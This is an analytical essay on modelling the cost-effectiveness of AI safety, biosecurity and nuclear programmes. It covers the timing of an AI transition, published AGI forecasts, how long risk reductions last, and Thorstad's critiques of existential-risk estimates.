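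Converting progress into dates means counting the calendar years it takes to reach a given level. In a year without a setback, civilisation advances one progress year. A smaller catastrophe can set it back, perhaps by 50 progress years, and it then has to pass through the same dangerous levels again. If civilisation collapses and rebuilds, progress is usually slower because earlier generations have used up the most accessible resources. The calculator represents this by multiplying *C* by a fixed factor for each rebuilding. A technology that is 20 progress years away will therefore arrive in 20 calendar years at the earliest, and on average somewhat later. The calculator reports the probability of eventually becoming an interstellar civilisation rather than these dates, but the developer lists the number of years until success or extinction as a feature to add.

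The first release also doesn't model AI as a separate threat. The developer would like to split every state of civilisation into pre-AGI and post-AGI versions, with a much lower extinction risk from AI in the latter. This would tie a lump of risk to a level of technology.

Counting in progress years distinguishes two kinds of late transition that fall on the same calendar date. Suppose that pandemic risk in the three-programme example grows with biotechnology, starting at 0.05% a year and rising by 0.001 percentage points with each progress year. If AI arrives in year 50 because it needs 50 years of progress, pandemic risk climbs to about 0.1% a year by then, and the AI programme's lead over biosecurity is 3 to 1. If AI needs only 20 years of progress, but setbacks and slow growth stretch them over 50 calendar years, pandemic risk reaches only about 0.07% a year, and the lead is 3.7 to 1.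 With a constant pandemic risk, the lead is 4.4 to 1 in both cases.

The difference is larger if technology speeds up, for example because AI accelerates research in general before the transition. If 50 years of progress in biotechnology fit into the five calendar years before the transition, AI's lead is 30 to 1, compared with 44 to 1 if pandemic risk is constant. Anyone who expects a rapid and early transition should probably raise the yearly pandemic risk as well as shorten the era.

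The detailed calculator requires around 65 parameters and can take several minutes to run. Its developer admits that the inputs are guesses, and they make a large difference to the results. A fall back to a preindustrial society is 44% as bad as extinction with a pessimistic set of inputs and 17% as bad with an optimistic set. For ranking AI against biosecurity, most users would do better to assume that advanced AI arrives at a single date and to test a few different dates.

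### Uncertain dates and slow starts

If the transition is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 50, the lump encoding has the AI programme raising the chance of survival by an average of 0.098 percentage points and the biosecurity programme by 0.012, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The year-50 case accounts for 91% of the biosecurity programme's value but only about half of the AI programme's.

Averaging the ratios instead of the gains would give 24 to 1, which is three times too high.

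Planning on the median date can be even worse. If the odds shift slightly, to 55% for year 5 and 45% for year 50, the median date is year 5 and the implied lead is 44 to 1. If the percentages are swapped, the median date is year 50 and the implied lead is 4 to 1. The correct leads are 8.9 to 1 and 7.6 to 1, respectively.

The mean date works much better here, because biosecurity's value is almost proportional to the number of years before the transition. With even odds, the mean is year 27.5, and the rule of thumb gives 222 ÷ 27.5, or about 8. This shortcut fails for programmes whose effects lapse before the transition. Forecasters often give a median or a most likely year instead, and both tend to fall before the mean when there is a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, their scenario of runaway AI progress, in 2027 because it was their most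 likely year, and later added a note that their medians were somewhat later. A biosecurity funder who took 2027 as the date would have left most of the work's potential benefit out of the estimate.

The effect of a programme's start-up time also depends on the date of the transition. Muñoz Morán assumes that a programme begins to reduce risk immediately, but real programmes must first hire people, do the research and persuade somebody to act on it. For biosecurity, a delay shortens the period in which the programme reduces risk. A three-year delay reduces the programme's value by 6% if the transition comes in year 50, and by 60% if it comes in year 5. For AI work with a lump, a delay doesn't reduce the programme's value if the programme is ready before the transition, but eliminates it otherwise.

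A delay can widen or narrow AI's lead. With even odds of a transition in year 5 or year 50, delaying both programmes by three years raises the lead from 8 to 1 to 9 to 1, because only biosecurity loses value. A six-year delay makes both programmes miss the early transition, so the AI programme loses half its value, biosecurity loses a fifth, and the lead drops to 5 to 1. A modeller who used a constant yearly risk would miss these changes, because a delay would then take almost exactly the same share of value from each programme at any given date.

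### Forecasts in late 2026

Published forecasts currently range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

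The group has revised its dates quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly and became more confident in them. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. In November, Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance of this happening so soon. Their new calculations gave arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They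 published in a hurry, warned of possible errors and relied heavily on a single report, which gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate for the pace of progress.

Much later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

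| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
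| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |

The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives an unconditional median of around 2057. A modeller who enters 2050 leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, and those cases contribute most to biosecurity's value.

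Definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project gives the automation of all white-collar work, which is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, a better chance of happening before 2028 than the median LEAP expert gives AGI by 2039. Other forecasts don't define AGI. In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* simply predicts "AGI 2027", which makes the prediction hard to score.

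A cost-effectiveness model needs the date when the transition's extinction risk occurs, and none of these forecasters gives it directly. A superhuman AI researcher would presumably arrive before that date, but perhaps only shortly before. In *AI 2027*, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year.

In the three-programme example with a lump, counting from the end of 2026, AI leads biosecurity by 222 to 1 if the transition comes at the end of 2027 and by about 9 to 1 if it comes in 2050. Someone who thinks these two dates are equally likely should use a ratio of 18 to 1, with 96% of biosecurity's expected value coming from the 2050 case.

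### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the last two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by different groups, reports that in January 2025 company leaders gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though they did not clearly define AGI.

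The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models had already reached 94% by September.

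Forecasts over a few months have also been too conservative. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours. Within weeks, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, although that measurement was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours). By early March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

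Progress was also faster than the LEAP panel expected on a stricter version of the test, which requires success 80% of the time. The panel's experts expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

There are exceptions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was a cybersecurity test, on which models scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, though within Todd's stated margin of uncertainty. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. The most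 aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July.

This evidence makes it reasonable to move LEAP's dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. An error of a year or two in forecasting a benchmark does not show how large the error in the AGI date is, and the panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming strong professionals in every desk-based occupation. 80,000 Hours also cautions that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to radically new ones decades away. This uncertainty is a reason to keep a wide distribution with substantial weight on the next few years, rather than to replace 2050 with 2027.

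### Updating a date from 2023

Models from 2023 often need a new date for the arrival of advanced AI. One of Muñoz Morán's growth curves for the value of the future has an example setting that puts an explosion in value a few decades away, "perhaps because of transformative AI". A user of that curve has to change the date in both the curve and the risk profile, because the two are not linked.

According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, the median expert in 2023 expected human-level AI in about 2045–2047, and the forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 2040. The wiki's latest Metaculus figure is November 2027, so a date taken from Metaculus in 2023 would now be about 12 years too late by that measure. The 2023 expert date is 18 to 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman researcher and three to five years earlier than LEAP's median.

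In late 2023, a user who expected the transition at the end of 2045 would have set the first era at 22 years, giving AI a lead of 10 to 1 over biosecurity in the three-programme example. Eras run from the present, so a user who still expects that date must now make the first era three years shorter, which raises the lead to 12 to 1. If the user now expects the transition at the end of 2028, the lead is 111 to 1. If the user gives 2028 an 80% chance and 2045 the other 20%, the lead is about 41 to 1, and the 2045 case still accounts for 70% of biosecurity's value.

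## How long a reduction in risk lasts

If AI risk is concentrated at the AI transition, an AI programme is worth nearly the same whether the transition comes in year 5 or year 50, provided that the programme's effect on the risk lasts until then. How long the effect lasts is called persistence. The effect is less likely to last until a later transition, so someone who expects the transition in 2045 instead of 2028 has to ask whether today's AI safety work will still reduce the risk by then.

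### Short effects and long benefits

Persistence is separate from the size of a reduction. If the yearly risk is constant, the two are nearly interchangeable, so removing 1% of the risk for 20 years achieves about as much as removing 2% for ten. But if the AI risk all falls in year 20, a programme that cuts the risk by 2% for only the first ten years does nothing to reduce it.

Persistence also differs from how long the benefit lasts. If the biosecurity programme in the three-programme example works for only ten years, it raises the chance of survival by 0.0044 percentage points. If surviving would give humanity another million years, this increase adds 44 years of human existence on average, nearly all of them long after the programme has stopped working.

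The same pattern appears in Muñoz Morán's example of a risky century followed by a safer period, in which the future is worth about 5,117 years like the present one. An action that halves the yearly risk of 0.2229% for the first five years raises the total to about 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years. It raises the chance of surviving the first five years from 98.9% to 99.4%, which raises the chance of reaching each later year by the same proportion. Only about 0.02 of the 28.6 years fall within the five years when the action reduces risk.

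### Adding persistence to the model

Ord's original model fixed persistence at one century. Thorstad also considered a permanent reduction, but nobody had studied the range in between. Muñoz Morán let persistence be any whole number of years *P*. For example, if the yearly risks are 50%, 50%, 20%, 40% and 10%, and an action halves them with a persistence of three, they become 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The gain is the difference between the two values of the future:

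gain = (*p*′₁ − *p*₁)*v*₁ + (*p*′₂ − *p*₂)*v*₂ + (*p*′₃ − *p*₃)*v*₃ + …

Here *p*′ₜ is the chance that humanity survives to the end of year *t* with the action, and *p*ₜ is the chance without it.

Muñoz Morán tried persistences of 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years, with an action that removes 0.01% of the yearly risk. The table converts some of the results into days of the world as it is now, assuming every year has the same value. In the last column, humanity passes through two dangerous periods instead of one.

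| Persistence | Constant risk | Time of perils | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.65 days | 0.53 days |
| 5 years | 0.18 days | 3.2 days | 2.7 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 140 days |

In every column, persistence has diminishing returns over the very long run. Under constant risk, an effect that lasts 2,000 years is worth 443 times as much as one that lasts a single year, not 2,000 times. (Muñoz Morán's text says that persistence can raise the value by up to 30 times in this case, which the tabulated results exceed by a wide margin.)

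### Why the returns diminish

Muñoz Morán attributes the diminishing returns to the falling chance of survival. A programme that lowers the risk in year 300 helps only if humanity survives until then, and humanity is less likely to reach later years.

For constant risk and a small relative risk reduction *f*, this leads to a simple formula. Lowering the risk in year *j* makes survival to every later year more likely by about *f* × *r*. If humanity reaches year *j*, it can expect about 1/*r* more years. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the reduction in year *j* is worth *f* years times the chance of reaching year *j*. Adding up the first *P* years gives

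gain ≈ *f* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*P*) ÷ *r*

With *f* at 0.01% and *r* at 0.2229%, this reproduces the column for constant risk. It also gives the value of a permanent reduction, *f* ÷ *r*, as about 16.4 days. That is only slightly more than the value of a reduction lasting 2,000 years, and only five times that of one lasting a century.

Under the formula, the returns to longer persistence also diminish slowly. If risk is constant, an extra year is worth only about 25% more for an effect that lasts one year than for an effect that lasts 100, because humanity still has an 80% chance of surviving a century. Muñoz Morán, however, concludes that the extra year is much more valuable for the shorter effect. An effect that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts a year, so value is almost exactly proportional to persistence over the range that a real programme is likely to achieve.

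The conclusion holds much better under the time of perils, but for a different reason. The returns to persistence hardly diminish during the dangerous period, and 50 years of persistence are worth 50 times as much as one. When the period ends, after about a century in these results, the value of an extra year drops to about 1/22 of what it was, because the programme has only 1/22 as much risk to reduce. With two dangerous periods, an effect that lasts 2,000 years is worth more than under the time of perils, because it also covers the second period.

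If the value of the future grows over time, the returns to persistence diminish even more slowly. With cubic growth, 500 years of persistence are worth 494 times as much as one year, even under constant risk, because most of the value lies so far ahead that the chance of reaching year 500 makes little difference.

Muñoz Morán suspects that persistence rarely exceeds 50 years. Some programmes may reduce risk a lot for a short time, and others a little for a long time, but few are likely to reduce it a lot for a long time. Within that limit, persistence can change the estimated value of a programme by a factor of about 50. Assumptions about growth can change it by a factor of millions, but a larger future raises the value of all programmes that prevent extinction, while persistence can differ from one programme to the next. Persistence therefore matters more for choosing between AI, biosecurity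 and nuclear work than for comparing any of them with malaria nets.

### Persistence in the three-programme example

In the table below, only the persistence of the three programmes changes. The transition still comes at the end of year 20, and all three dangers end with it.

| Persistence | AI gain (percentage points) | Biosecurity gain | Nuclear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0009 |
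| 10 years | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| 20 years or more | 0.099 | 0.0089 | 0.0036 |

If a reduction in risk lasts ten years instead of 20, biosecurity and nuclear work lose half their value and AI work loses all its value. At 19 years, biosecurity work would keep 95% of its value, but AI work would still have none. A reduction that lasts longer than 20 years adds no further value for any of the three.

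Nobody knows the date of the transition, so the AI programme's value drops gradually rather than suddenly as persistence shortens. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 50. If the effects last as long as the risks do, AI leads biosecurity by 8 to 1. If all effects last only five years, the AI programme misses the later transition and loses half its value, but biosecurity loses more than 80%, so AI's lead grows to 23 to 1. If they last only four years, the AI programme is worthless. Shorter persistence can therefore favour either cause, depending on whether the effects still last until the early transition dates.

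Very long persistence helps biosecurity only if pandemic risk continues too. If the yearly pandemic risk of 0.05% continues until year 100 and the biosecurity programme works throughout, the programme adds 0.043 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.095 for the AI programme. AI's lead then falls to about 2 to 1. Biosecurity would need an effective window of about 222 years to match the AI programme.

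The CCM does not allow effects to last that long. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the level of risk for a few decades but not permanently, and the tool describes a successful project's effect as the reduction it achieves "before it is rendered obsolete". If "a few decades" means 30 years, AI's lead in this example cannot fall below 7 to 1, however long pandemic risk continues. This assumption favors AI work if the transition is near, because the effect of every successful AI project then lasts long enough to matter. A few decades is a sensible middle value, but assuming similar persistence for a law, a stockpile and a research result hides differences that could change the ranking.

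### Laws, stockpiles, treaties and alignment methods

These models do not estimate persistence from data. Muñoz Morán offers the 50-year limit as a hypothesis and says the subject probably deserves its own report. Until somebody measures persistence more systematically, modellers have to reason from individual cases.

Laws can be short-lived. Muñoz Morán imagines a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which the next government repeals after five years. Clatterbuck uses a similar example and contrasts it with programmes that affect risk for a century or more. Even five years may be optimistic. President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law that takes effect now and lasts five years would still be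 in force for a transition in 2028, but not for one in 2045.

A law's effect can also outlast the law. If a restriction delays the transition by two years, a later repeal does not necessarily undo the delay, and safety researchers keep whatever they learned in the meantime. But if developers have stockpiled chips and ideas and catch up quickly after the repeal, little of the delay remains. A modeller should therefore estimate how long the risk stays lower, which may be longer or shorter than the law stays in force.

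Clatterbuck rates masks and air filtration highly for risk-averse donors because they are unlikely to backfire, their effects are fairly well understood, and they do some good even if no extinction-level pandemic ever comes. Clatterbuck also reports that in Duffy's modelling, some low-risk projects look as good as cage-free hen campaigns under risk-averse decision rules if the projects' effects last long enough.

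But the disposable respirators in a stockpile typically have a shelf life of about five years, so a funder who wants to protect people for 20 years has to buy them four times. This costs roughly four times as much as five years of protection, so the benefit per dollar stays about the same. A model that includes only the price of the first purchase but assumes a persistence of 20 years makes the stockpile look about four times as cost-effective as it is. Reusable respirators or better ventilation in buildings might cost more at first and still be cheaper over the whole period.

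Arms-control treaties have often lasted decades. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was in force from 1972 to 2002, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty from 1988 to 2019. Both ended after the United States withdrew. A nuclear programme with a persistence of 30 years would cover the whole risk period in the three-programme example, and 60% of it if the transition came in year 50. These two cases are weak evidence of how long treaties usually last, because they leave out treaties still in force, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

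The time a treaty is in force is also an imperfect measure of its effect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. A treaty's effect can also outlast it. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the treaty's end did not restore them. For nuclear work, whether the effect is good or bad may be less certain than how long it lasts. Clatterbuck warns that a measure meant to prevent nuclear war could make one more likely, because governments react to each other in complicated ways.

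The persistence of an alignment method (a technique for making AI systems do what people want) depends on how much AI changes before the transition. A method that works well on current systems may be useless for systems built in a different way. Suppose that in each year there is a 10% chance that new technology makes the method obsolete. It then has a 59% chance of lasting five years, a 12% chance of lasting 20 and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50. If the biosecurity programme becomes obsolete at the same rate, the comparison looks like this:

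| Transition at the end of | Effects last as long as the risk | 10% chance of obsolescence each year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | AI leads 44 to 1 | AI leads 36 to 1 |
| Year 20 | AI leads 11 to 1 | AI leads 3.4 to 1 |
| Year 50 | AI leads 4 to 1 | Biosecurity leads 8 to 1 |

The biosecurity programme reduces some risk before it becomes obsolete, whereas the AI programme has to last until the transition to reduce any, so a late transition reverses their ranking. The 10% figure is invented, and probably too pessimistic for research that later methods build on. Even if nobody uses the original technique in year 20, it may still have lowered the risk by helping researchers find a better one. But the example shows that people with long timelines need a specific reason to believe that current AI safety work will still matter at the transition. This is much less necessary for people who expect the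 transition within two or three years.

### What would have happened anyway

Persistence also depends on what other people would have done. Besides political and technological change, one reason Muñoz Morán gives to doubt very long effects is that somebody else would probably have taken a similar action eventually. A footnote describes an action in year 1 that lowers risk for ten years, when another actor would otherwise have done the same thing in year 5. Muñoz Morán leaves the question of how to measure the first action's persistence for future work.

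The definition of persistence gives an answer once one knows how the other actor responds. There are several possibilities:

- The other actor goes ahead in year 5 regardless, and the second action adds nothing while the first is working. The first action then makes a difference only in years 1 to 4.
- The other actor waits and steps in when the first effect ends. Protection now runs from year 1 to year 20 instead of from year 5 to year 14, so the first action adds ten years.
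- The other actor sees that somebody has dealt with the problem and never acts. Protection runs from year 1 to year 10 instead of from year 5 to year 14. The first action adds four years at the start and removes four at the end.

In the last case, the gains and losses nearly cancel if the yearly risk is constant. If the risk is concentrated at the transition in year 12, the first action does harm, because the other actor's work would have been in effect then. This case is extreme, but a milder version is plausible whenever an early programme makes a problem look solved.

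The CCM's animal welfare module raises the same issue. It has a setting for how long an intervention's effects last. A Rethink Priorities team member thought of this as the time until the same policy would have come anyway, but said a user could also treat it as the time until companies break their promises. A user should take whichever comes first. If companies would keep a cage-free commitment for 20 years, but a new law would have forced the same change on them in eight, the commitment has a persistence of eight years.

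One commenter on the CCM's launch post pointed out that a programme might raise later risk, because money spent on reducing risk in 2025 is no longer available in 2026. How much this matters depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. If the funder would have spent it on similar work a year later, the programme mostly moves protection forward by a year. That is worth very little if the risk is constant, but it can be worth a great deal if the risk is concentrated around an AI transition that comes before the later programme would have been ready.

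### Could a reduction be permanent?

An aligned superintelligence might permanently lower existential risk, but the CCM assumes that reductions in risk fade. Rethink Priorities suggested working around this assumption by entering a very low risk for the years after the next century.

This works if aligned superintelligence and extinction are the only possible outcomes. Raising the chance of aligned superintelligence by 0.1 percentage points then lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount. A project's effect needs to last only until the transition, because anyone who survives it is safe afterwards. The three-programme example works this way, so a model with temporary effects can represent it without loss.

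The workaround fails if humanity might survive without becoming safe. *Charting the precipice*, an essay on the time of perils, lists several ways this could happen. Technical or political difficulties might prevent anyone from building transformative AI. AI might raise economic growth for a while and leave people richer but not safer. Even an aligned AI might not reduce existential risk much, because resources are limited and the risks are complex, or because technological progress makes them worse. A project that moves the world from one of these outcomes to lasting safety lowers the yearly risk in the centuries that follow, rather than preventing extinction at the transition. The CCM has no setting for such a project.

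A user can still estimate the value of such a project by running the model with two sets of risk eras. Suppose that humanity survives the transition in year 20, and then has a 50% chance of lasting safety and a 50% chance of facing a 0.1% extinction risk every year. Within the CCM's default horizon of about 1,000 years, the world lasts another 980 years in the safe case and an expected 624 in the risky one. Raising the chance of safety by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1% of the difference, or 0.36 years of the world's existence. Raising the chance of surviving the transition by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.80 years, more than twice as much.

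A longer horizon reverses this order. If the model counts a million years, the safe future is worth nearly a million years and the risky one only about 1,000. Raising the chance of safety by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 999 years. Raising the chance of survival by the same amount is worth 500, because survival still leads to the risky future half the time. The CCM leaves out permanent effects, so how much it misses depends on the cutoff year. Over 1,000 years the omission is modest, but for users who care about the very long run, the CCM could miss more than half of what an AI project achieves.

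An aligned superintelligence would be a clear exception to Muñoz Morán's hypothesis that large and lasting reductions in risk are rare, but a single project can usually make only a small difference to whether anyone builds one. The replacement problem also applies. If another developer would have built an equally safe system two years later, the project brings lasting safety forward by two years, and its value depends on the chance of a catastrophe during those two years. A project's effect is permanent only if the world eventually becomes safe and would never have done so without the project.

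## Whether and when the period of high risk ends

The value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would survive afterwards, which depends in turn on whether the present period of high risk ever ends. Many people who work on existential risk put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20% this century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that such a high estimate adds surprisingly little to the case for their work unless they also expect the risk to fall soon and by a large amount.

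### If the risk stays constant

Thorstad starts from Ord's model, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*, and survivors can expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. As in the yearly version of the model, *r* cancels, and the gain is

*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

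When the risk is higher, the same relative reduction removes more of it, but the future being protected is shorter. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%, and the value of the future from 4 to 4.1 centuries. With a risk of 2% per century, the same relative reduction also adds 0.1 centuries, raising the value from 49 to 49.1. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century at either level of risk.

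Measuring the reduction in percentage points makes things worse for pessimists. Lowering this century's risk by one point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%. (Thorstad compares reductions of equal size rather than equal cost, and a point may well be cheaper to remove when the risk is high.)

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but the increase is largest for people who think the risk is low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

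| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If the value of each century grows cubically, the hundredth century is worth a million times as much as the first, but a civilisation that faces a 20% risk every century is almost certain not to reach it. Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little value if the risk stays high. With a 20% risk per century and no growth in value, cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every century forever adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

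### If the danger passes

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level *q*. The safe period, once humanity reaches it, is worth *v* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

An action this century still raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*, but there is now more to survive for. Humanity can expect to live through (1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) ÷ *r* dangerous centuries, counting this one, and has a chance of (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) of reaching the safe period. Multiplying everything out gives

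gain = *f* × *v* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The part before the plus sign is never more than *f* × *v*, so any very large value has to come from the safe period. Suppose that the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, and that the action removes a tenth of this century's risk. The dangerous centuries contribute 0.036 and the safe period contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or 15.98, for a total of 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160 for this case, but its table has the correct figure.)

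| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the remaining time.

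In a short time of perils, however, a high present risk strengthens the case for reducing it. The value that the later safe period adds to risk reduction grows with the risk per century, *r*, as long as *r* is below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if that risk is 20%, but only 2 if it is 2%. With 20 dangerous centuries, it is worth 0.4 centuries at 20% risk and 1.4 at 2%. Thorstad's warning therefore applies to pessimists who expect a long period of danger, and much less to people who expect AI to end that period within decades.

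For those people, the exact date of the AI transition hardly changes the value of the future. A yearly risk of 0.2229%, which adds up to 20% over a century, leaves a 95.6% chance of surviving 20 years and an 89.4% chance of surviving 50. Moving the end of the high-risk period from year 20 to year 50 therefore reduces the value of the safe period by about 6.5%. Lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% per century multiplies that value by ten.

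### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common estimates exaggerate the value of existential risk work because of three errors: confusing cumulative risk with risk per century, ignoring background risk and neglecting how populations change.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many pessimists believe it is now.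 Nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the millionth century. Bostrom's estimate is right for an action taken now only if the danger ends after this century, because this century's risk is then the same as the cumulative risk.

Background risk is the risk from everything that a programme does not address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie left it out when they estimated that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would save life-years at a cost of $5 each. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion, but people who survive a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover.

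To include those dangers, suppose the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. It still raises the chance of surviving the century by five in a million, given Thorstad's simplifying assumption that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never occur in the same century. Each century humanity then lives through contains a trillion life-years, so the result depends on how many centuries humanity can expect to survive.

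| Total extinction risk in each later century | Expected centuries, counting this one | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10,000 | $5 |
| 0.01% | 6,300 | $8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $50 |
| 1% | 100 | $500 |
| 20% | 5 | $10,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. The biosecurity spending is more cost-effective than that if the later risk is below roughly 0.2% per century. The original estimate of $5 per life-year is right if this century is the last dangerous one, so the objection about background risk is an objection to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad mostly sets aside in this paper.

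Thorstad's own figures for a 20% risk in every century are $250 to $1,000. They are lower than $10,000 because the table lists the smallest biological risk in this estimate as 0.5%, apparently by mistake, instead of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 0.05%. Two other, much lower estimates of the biological risk give costs between $35,000 and $3.1 million. A programme that removed 1% of the biological risk in every century, rather than just this one, would reduce the $10,000 to $2,000.

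The objection about population does not depend on the time of perils. Bostrom and others multiply the number of people a planet or galaxy could support by how long it would stay habitable. Demographers expect the world's population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by about 2100 and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If 30 billion people live 80 years each, the future contains 2.4 trillion life-years, and the biosecurity spending costs about $21,000 per life-year even with no background risk.

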